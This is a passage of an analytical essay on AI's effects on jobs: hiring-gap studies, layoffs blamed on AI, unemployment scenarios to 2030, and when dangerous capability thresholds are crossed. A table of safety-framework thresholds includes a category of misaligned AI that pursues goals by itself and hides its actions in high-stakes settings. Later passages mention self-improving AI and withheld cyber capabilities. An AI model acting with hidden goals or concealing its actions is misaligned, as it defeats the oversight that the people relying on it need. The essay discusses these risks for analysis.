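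Both tests have weaknesses. The sensitivity measure comes from before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old. The test by Frank and colleagues relies on one national interest rate, which was high for most of the period since ChatGPT, so the regression is unlikely to separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI. It also measures benefit claims, not junior hiring. Higher rates probably explain a good part of the general hiring slowdown and some of the early gap, but they are a poor explanation for why the gap was still widening in 2026.

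Technology firms had reasons besides AI to cut hiring. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply as the pandemic boom ended. A tax change that year also made American companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so a drop in hiring from either cause could be mistaken for an effect of AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues get almost the same estimate when they leave out computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they leave out technology firms. Over-hiring in technology therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap, though other white-collar employers may have over-hired too.

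Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the decline. New recruits who rarely meet their colleagues learn more slowly and take more of senior staff's time to supervise, so a firm whose staff work from home has good reason to hire people who already know the job. The occupations that suit remote work are also largely the ones exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

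Lambert and Schindler compared the AI and remote-work explanations using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested each explanation alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with high exposure than in those with low exposure. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. They found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The timing also fits the remote-work explanation. The junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, as Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

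In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work takes at most three points off the gap, and young workers have also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors from job titles and career histories on online profiles, while the payroll study uses workers' actual ages.

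Neither side has clearly won. When two measures overlap this much, a regression has to rely on the few occupations where they differ, and small errors in either measure can change which one appears to explain the decline. But Lambert and Schindler simulated such errors and found that the errors in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. They also limit their claim to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and don't rule out large effects of AI.

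The last rival explanation concerns graduates. A larger supply of them, which people often blame, could explain why more graduates are unemployed, but it would not by itself reduce the number of young people in graduate jobs. For that number to fall, something must also have made employers want fewer graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider one possibility, that pandemic schooling left recent graduates less well prepared.

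Their estimates are most vulnerable to the possibility that demand for graduates fell generally. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9 among firms with records since 2018, and from 19 to 6 among the larger set of firms, where it is no longer statistically significant. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen whether or not the work is highly exposed to AI, as it would in a general slump in demand for graduates.

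The researchers respond that adjusting for degrees could remove some of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. They also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which poor university preparation can't explain. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as a range. That is reasonable, but the estimates are imprecise. With all three adjustments, shown in the last row of the table, the estimated gap is 8 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed workers.

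### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect where it should have been easiest to find, among people aged 22 to 25 who had recently finished a bachelor's degree. These graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 only with earlier summers. They found that recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found some evidence that it had risen more in occupations suited to remote work, which supports Lambert and Schindler's case.

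This result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a hiring gap, which can open without raising unemployment.

Danish records allow a more direct test because they can be linked to surveys of who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked them and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler. In a second round of the research, summarised by Frank and colleagues, almost everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them, and there was still no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different amounts, but they had done so before ChatGPT, so simply comparing the two groups would wrongly credit AI with the difference. However, the pay and hours of people in work reveal little about people whom firms never hired.

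The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the shares of the whole American workforce in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI. When the lab published its first study, those shares had barely changed since late 2022, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported. They were still flat in early March 2026, according to the essay *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier decades, but it had begun to do so before generative AI. The lab's June update again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

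The Yale results are consistent with the payroll study, because the hiring gap is too small to show up clearly in a measure that covers workers of all ages.

Some studies that measure adoption directly do find an effect. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared American firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI with firms that didn't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to do so. Frank and colleagues add that junior employment in this study began to flatten in mid-2022. In the payroll data, employment of exposed young workers also fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other ways.

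A rough calculation puts AI's share of the 19% gap at between a third and two-thirds. It assumes the gap opened at an even pace, so that about 6 points had appeared by the end of 2023, before the firm-adjusted estimates show a significant decline. AI might have caused the other 13 points, or about 6 of them if education is a separate cause and accounts for half, as the adjusted estimates suggest. Lambert and Schindler's results would support a lower figure, possibly close to zero. The evidence for some effect since 2024 seems better than the evidence for none, mainly because the gap has kept growing and is concentrated among the young in jobs where people use AI to replace labour. No current study can exclude either end of the range.

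### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Voters are much more likely to hear about a company that blames AI for its layoffs than about a disputed statistical analysis. Such announcements can therefore provoke a political reaction to AI job losses whether or not AI caused the layoffs.

The usual count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the job cuts American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of these to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the figures. That is 21% of the total, compared with under 5% a year earlier.

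The share of cuts blamed on AI exaggerates the change, because other cuts fell so much. Government cuts alone dropped by 92% after a very high total in 2025. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same number blamed on AI would have been 12% of the total. But that number is 2.6 times what it was a year earlier, so employers are clearly citing AI more.

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times October's figure. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI. This could make people who had thought of AI as a problem for programmers fear it too.

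The totals are still small. The cuts blamed on AI in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million people who, according to *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*, lose a job nationwide each month. The cuts are also plans, some of them long-term. Procter & Gamble, for instance, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which means many of the people affected are still at work.

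There are good reasons to suspect that employers overstate AI's role in layoffs, which critics call AI washing. Chief executives can look forward-looking by blaming AI, and avoid looking careless for having hired too many people. The research firm Oxford Economics said in January that it suspected some companies of doing this. It argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be rising quickly, and it wasn't. That is a fair argument against mass replacement, but productivity data can't show whether AI caused a hundred thousand or so announced cuts, because losing so few jobs would barely affect national productivity.

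*Much Ado About... What, Precisely?* also quotes Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, who says that companies blaming AI for job cuts often mean that they expect it to cover the work later, and that they blame AI because they think investors want to hear it. Investors did reward the payments company Block in February, when its shares rose 18% the day after its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 of more than 10,000 jobs and credited AI. Block's gross profit was up 24% on the year, so the cut was not a response to financial distress, but Dorsey also acknowledged that part of it dealt with over-hiring during the pandemic. An announcement like this can have several causes, but Challenger has to assign it to one in its count.

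Job cuts made in the hope that AI will do the work later are hard to classify. The jobs are gone, and they would still exist if nobody had heard of AI. But the cuts are better evidence of what executives believe than of what the models can do, and a firm may have to hire people again if AI can't do the work. It isn't clear how common such cuts are. In a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

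Nobody has checked the layoff announcements one by one, so we can't reliably estimate how much employers overstate AI's role. The existing evidence is more about why employers might blame AI than whether AI caused the cuts. AI surely did cause some of them, and a Californian finding of higher layoffs among AI-exposed graduates suggests this.

Undercounting may be the larger error. A company that stops recruiting graduates because AI now does their work has no layoffs to announce, so it adds nothing to Challenger's count, even if those graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work. Many do, according to Gaines's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since Challenger began tracking them in 2023. If AI accounts for one in seven of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, it has eliminated about the same number, mostly without an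 announcement.

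## Forecasting how fast adoption becomes unemployment

AI has probably contributed to the hiring gap, but it has not yet raised national unemployment. Before a model that can draft contracts leaves lawyers unemployed, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, employers have to adopt it and use it to replace lawyers rather than assist them, and the displaced lawyers have to be unable to find other jobs. A delay at any of these steps postpones visible job loss.

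Reliability matters because checking takes time. Tawil points out that a person may still have to check all of a model's work even if 99% of it is correct. If a report takes an hour to write and half an hour to check, an AI that wrote it instantly would only double the number of reports one person could produce.

Lack of ability is becoming less of an obstacle to AI adoption. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of tasks that take experienced professionals about seven hours each. On a sample of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. But employers may keep their data in dozens of old, incompatible systems and may not know who is liable for an expensive mistake. Licensing rules in law, medicine and finance also limit what AI may do. Tawil expects firms to need years, perhaps decades, to resolve these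 problems.

Firms that adopt AI may not need fewer people. A study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 found that they increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. But Tawil imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them, so output per worker rises and three jobs disappear. The effect on jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If legal advice cost half as much, people would probably buy more of it, but perhaps not twice as much.

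### How widely firms and workers use AI

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Large firms were more likely to use it, so the firms that used AI employed 32% of workers. By December 2026, about a quarter of businesses used AI, according to the bureau.

These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses it for one task. Surveys of individuals have the same problem. A study discussed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of hours must have grown since then, but the gap between trying AI and relying on it probably remains.

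Korinek and colleagues, who wrote their paper for Anthropic's research institute, estimate the amount of work directly. Judging by what people use Claude for in their jobs, they put the tasks that AI affected in mid-2026 at about 14% of all work in the economy. They then assume that people used AI for about 10% of the instances of those tasks. (An instance is a single performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract.) That gives

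0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014,

so AI was involved in about 1.4% of the country's work. The researchers consider the 14% conservative, partly because it relies on data from late 2025. The 10% is little more than an informed guess.

The 1.4% figure makes it very unlikely that AI has caused mass unemployment. The affected tasks make up 22% of the work in office, sales, professional and management jobs but only 1% in other jobs. This is consistent with a hiring gap confined to exposed occupations.

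### The case for decades of diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long delay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but only over decades.

Their argument divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and professional norms change to make good use of them. Each stage can only move so fast, and the later stages hold back the earlier ones because developers need to see how a product fails in ordinary use before they can improve it. Second Thoughts illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. By contrast, self-driving cars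 have taken about two decades because their developers had to test them on real roads.

On this view, better models do little to speed up the last two stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their position, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. The very fast technical progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute their position, though evidence that firms were reorganising around AI much faster than they did around earlier technologies would.

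Electricity is the usual precedent. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how, from the mid-1890s until about 1920, many factories installed an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that had carried power from the steam engine to the machines. The new equipment therefore didn't make the factories much better. Productivity growth across the economy did not speed up until more than half of industry had adopted electric power. By Tawil's account, manufacturers took more than forty years to redesign their factory floors and get the full benefit.

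Steam was also slow to produce gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, according to an article published by the IMF (2025). The industries that used steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, and employers had to move workers into factories before steam was much use to them.

People who expect AI to spread faster point to how quickly the public took up chatbots. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. For example, nearly a year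 after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

They concede that AI has removed one source of delay. In the 1990s people had to wait for computers and internet connections to become affordable, but a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once.

Second Thoughts suggests two better replies. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing workplaces without the reorganisation that electric motors required. And new companies that rely on AI from the start could take business from slower competitors, so an industry could change quickly even if most of its existing firms did not. Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

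The full benefit of electricity was slow to arrive, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform most workplaces by 2030 but a weaker reason to doubt that unemployment could rise by a few percentage points. Employers can cut jobs well before they get the full benefit of AI, or even just because they hope to get it. They can also stop hiring juniors without redesigning the firm, and the hiring gap opened while fewer than a quarter of firms were using AI.

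### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues mathematically model the steps from AI capability to unemployment in the American economy up to the start of 2030. In their model, AI can take over some tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of workers. It affects all other occupations, such as construction and care work, only indirectly.

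The researchers work through three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They don't present these scenarios as predictions or say how likely each one is. The table gives the main assumptions and results for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
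| Share of AI-done work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching for work in the other group (1 = own group) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying AI's reach by its adoption gives the share of all work that people or firms do with AI:

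- modest: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%
- substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%
- extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30%

Some of this work still needs a person, whom AI merely makes faster. The rest is automated, meaning that AI does it alone. Automation also creates some new tasks for people, such as checking the AI's output. If *m* is reach, *d* is adoption, *ψ* is the automated share and *ρ* is the number of new human tasks for each automated one, the net share of work that moves from people to machines is

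*m* × *d* × *ψ* × (1 − *ρ*).

This comes to 1% in the modest scenario (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5), nearly 7% in the substantial one (0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75) and 27% in the extreme one (0.30 × 0.9 × 1). AI use is 7.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but 27 times as much work moves to machines. Two forecasters who agree about how widely firms will use AI could therefore still make very different forecasts about jobs.

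The evidence for these later assumptions is thin. About half of conversations in Claude's chat app look like automation, as does about three-quarters of use through the API that businesses build on. A 90% share would mean that AI usually works alone. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half its rate from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks, which is much worse than either period.

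Losing a task does not always mean leaving an occupation. In the substantial scenario, nearly 7% of work moves to machines, but only 2.5% of workers have to leave cognitive occupations. The other affected workers move to cognitive tasks that still need people. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, 1.8% of all workers have moved to other occupations by 2030 and 0.7% still need to. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

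How hard it is to change occupation therefore has a large effect on unemployment. In normal times, about one in seven people who find work cross between cognitive and other occupations. To match this rate, a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is set in the model to be only 17% as effective as a search by someone who already does that work. The harsher scenarios reduce the figure to 8% and 4%, because unemployed managers and professionals cross over much less often than sales and office staff, and because many displaced people would be competing at once for jobs that employers had not yet created.

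### When unemployment would rise by two points

Without AI, unemployment in the model stays at 3.8%. By the start of 2030, AI adds 0.1 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.8 in the substantial one and 8.1 in the extreme one. Only the extreme scenario reaches the two-point rise that Hall expects to set off a backlash.

The paper gives no date for that rise, but a rough month-by-month calculation with its equations puts it in the first half of 2028, when AI would be doing about a tenth of all work. By 2030, the substantial scenario has slightly more AI use than that but less than half the extra unemployment, because the change is slower, some new tasks appear and displaced workers can move more easily.

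All three scenarios start with AI doing 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Under the model's curves for reach and adoption, that share would rise by the start of 2028 to about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Good data on how much work people do with AI could therefore distinguish the scenarios before unemployment did, though a survey that only asks firms whether they use AI probably could not.

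The substantial scenario could also be hard for voters to notice. In the model, about 0.63% of cognitive workers quit into unemployment each month in normal times, and shrinking firms leave those positions empty before they dismiss anyone. Cognitive employment in the substantial scenario falls by 3.9% over three and a half years, slowly enough for firms to avoid layoffs. In the extreme scenario it falls by 21.5%, mostly after 2027, and firms have to dismiss people.

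Unemployment also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If firms can cut the pay of cognitive workers, they have less reason to cut jobs. The researchers assume that half the gap between actual pay and the level that would keep everyone employed closes each year, and they also tried other speeds:

| | Unemployment in 2030 | Cognitive pay compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme, pay adjusts at once | 3.1% | −42.2% |
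| Extreme, standard assumption | 11.9% | −11.5% |
| Extreme, pay adjusts very slowly | 15.2% | +2.8% |
| Substantial, standard assumption | 4.6% | −0.3% |
| Substantial, pay adjusts very slowly | 5.2% | +1.4% |

In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by less than two percentage points even when pay adjusts very slowly. In the version of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts at once, unemployment is lower than it would be without AI, but office workers earn little more than half of what they otherwise would. A test based only on unemployment could miss this collapse in pay, which would surely make people angry. This case is unlikely, though, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

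Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, followed by rapid adoption. This weakens the hope that job losses will slow AI in time, because the automation of AI research is one of the thresholds after which a slowdown prevents much less harm. If Anthropic is right, AI has probably passed that threshold in the only one of these scenarios where unemployment rises by two points before 2030.

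The equations don't require self-improvement. The assumption that AI will be able to do half of all tasks is near the top of what Eloundou and colleagues judged feasible for language models in 2024. Very fast adoption of models not much better than today's might produce the same result, in which case the job losses could come before dangerous capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption can be so fast, though they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

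### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is consumer demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises. A fall in AI company shares could raise unemployment even if AI had displaced few people, and a recession might lead firms to automate work they otherwise wouldn't.

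The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could make it harder for office workers who lose their jobs to find manual work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. In the model, AI speeds up research, but the resulting discoveries do not lead to further automation. Some economists who reviewed an early draft thought this underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

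Other simplifications probably make the model's unemployment estimate too high. In the model, everyone who leaves a cognitive job keeps looking for work. In reality, some would retire, study or stop looking, so they wouldn't count as unemployed. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres and any government help. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, since cheaper services might attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed.

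The model's treatment of young people may be its biggest weakness as a guide to the politics of job loss. It does not distinguish workers by age or experience, and it spreads newcomers across the two groups of occupations and the unemployed in proportion to each group's size. It therefore cannot produce the hiring gap that already exists. Some reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

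### How other forecasts compare

In spring 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. That period ends in spring 2030, a few months after the model's end date. Most of his range is above 11.9%, the unemployment rate in the extreme scenario from his own company's economists.

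More than a year and a half later, unemployment was 4.0%. To reach even 10% by spring 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about 10 million, or roughly 250,000 a month. In 2026, employers announced an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month that they blamed on AI. Those announcements miss much of AI's effect on jobs, and adoption could accelerate, but the comparison shows roughly how much would have to change.

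Most economists expect far less. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast a temporary rise in unemployment of about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs over the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom many regard as sceptics, place their expectations about labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists.

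In a survey of academic economists that Tawil quotes, respondents on average expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes". Their caution therefore doesn't come only from doubts about the technology. They seem to think adoption will be slow, or that new jobs will replace the old ones.

Neither side's expertise is a strong reason to believe its forecast. Economists have centuries of evidence that new technology eventually creates jobs, but no experience of a technology that improves this fast across so many kinds of work. Acemoglu's estimate also predates the much stronger models of 2026. Amodei has seen the technology improve from close up, but that helps little in judging how quickly an insurance company will reorganise its claims department. His company also benefits if employers believe that AI can replace their staff.

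The public's views are closer to the economists' than to Amodei's. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was 4.6% unemployment in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario. A quarter of respondents gave answers that implied about 6% or more, a rise of roughly two points. Although unemployment has not risen, these respondents already hold beliefs that imply serious job losses are likely.

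### Ordinary automation first

These forecasts could conflict less than they seem to if they describe different periods. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI job losses to come in two phases. In the first, AI will be better than people at particular tasks, but people will still have to manage it and do the parts of a job that it can't. Some workers will lose out, as in earlier waves of automation. Others will benefit because cheaper services attract more customers, spending shifts towards work that only people can do, and new kinds of job appear.

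The second phase begins when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) can work without human help in so many fields that displaced workers have few other jobs to move to. In software, for example, programmers would first manage AI agents, and later whole firms of agents would deliver finished products. People could then keep their jobs only by working for low enough wages, but the cost of an AI agent can keep falling long after wages reach the minimum a person can live on.

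Leicht guesses that the second phase will follow the first by perhaps five years, and he refers readers to other people's forecasts for a better estimate. He expects AI to have trouble with physical work and with fuzzy tasks that are hard to train for, and he thinks a political backlash would also slow the spread of firms run by agents. If the hiring gap marks the start of the first phase, and AI began to contribute to it between 2024 and 2026, his guess would put the second phase between about 2029 and 2031.

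The order of the phases matters more than their exact dates. During the first phase, employment may stay high and the economy may grow, so people who predicted mass unemployment will seem wrong. Leicht worries that policymakers will stop listening to them shortly before their warnings come true. Korinek and colleagues similarly find that the present data fit either a modest scenario or the very beginning of an extreme one.

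Ordinary automation would probably not raise unemployment by two percentage points on its own. A political reaction is still possible during the first phase; Leicht thinks even fairly shallow disruption can help populists take over the debate.

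## Dating the dangerous capabilities

If AI is unlikely to raise American unemployment by two percentage points before 2028, a reaction to those job losses would come too late to prevent any threshold AI passes before then. Each kind of threshold has to be dated differently. A company trains and tests a dangerous model before announcing it, so the announcement gives the latest date by which the model existed inside the company. Such a model becomes widely available when a developer releases it without effective safeguards, or when a freely downloadable model matches it. AI research has not yet been automated, so that date has to be forecast.

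### How companies define dangerous levels

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the capability levels at which they promise stronger protections. The table summarises the levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as the company applied them in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Judgement on Mythos 5.1 |
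|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Stand in for the few leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | Not reached |
| Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Not reached |
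| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Pursue goals by itself, and hide what it does, in settings where people rely on it and give it access to sensitive assets | Applies, but risk is low |

When Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, it is applying the protections as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes the threshold. It first did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, under an earlier threshold with almost the same wording. The date of such a decision is when the company could no longer rule out the danger, and the ability itself may come later.

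Anthropic reports cyber abilities separately from these thresholds, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a cyber threshold. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first applied that level in February 2026, to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution.

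The frameworks also differ on what counts as automated research. Anthropic's threshold is that AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's highest level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold and fall well short of the other's.

In biology, the case for treating CB-1 as reached is fairly strong. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts averaged 0.22. CB-2 is much harder to judge. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called that decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

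Anthropic withholds the CB-2 label mainly because its models rarely produce new ideas. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world leader in the field. Testers also found that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and made mistakes only a specialist would catch. In a defensive exercise about a crop disease, though, graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists using the model from that of specialists using it.

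Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model is also below CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what result would have put it above. Without a stated score, we can't extrapolate when a model will cross the threshold. The next model could cross it, or the next five could fall short. The evidence supports only the claim that no public model had reached CB-2 by November 2026, in its developer's opinion.

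### Cyber came before job losses

The order of events is clearest in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many tests. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

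On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic said the model came in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Mythos 5 was modestly better at cybersecurity tasks than Mythos Preview. A public product therefore contained, behind filters, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release two months earlier.

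Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software company's archive page, reports that Anthropic suspended access on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, so the release may not have gone smoothly. Fable 5.1 was available for general use in September. Any user could ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still blocked riskier requests, and Anthropic had found no critical way around the safeguards. Anthropic kept the same division between Fable and Mythos in November, with Mythos open to cyber and biomedical organisations that apply for access (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

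Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch was less sure that the model made finding flaws much easier in practice. The review is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic accounts of April, but it hardly changes whether dangerous capabilities or visible job losses come first. On the earlier trend, the same ability to exploit flaws would have arrived around November 2026, when American unemployment was 4.0%.

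On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

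The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

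Outsiders can't judge how much damage the weaknesses could do while the details are secret. But the announcement does show that a dangerous capability can exist inside a few companies before it spreads. Two companies already have models that can find these weaknesses, and no slowdown could undo that. A slowdown could still delay other people's models from finding them, which would give governments and firms more time to replace the old cryptography. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others may not be far behind.

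AI therefore crossed the first threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities before job losses became visible. More destructive capabilities may still come, and a rule adopted later could affect those.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress towards automated AI research is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model METR fits a curve of the form

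*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time that a task takes a person, *P* is the model's chance of completing it, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. Many people think the term means that the AI works by itself for two hours, but it typically finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. The two hours is the time needed by someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, rather than by an employee who knows the firm's code.

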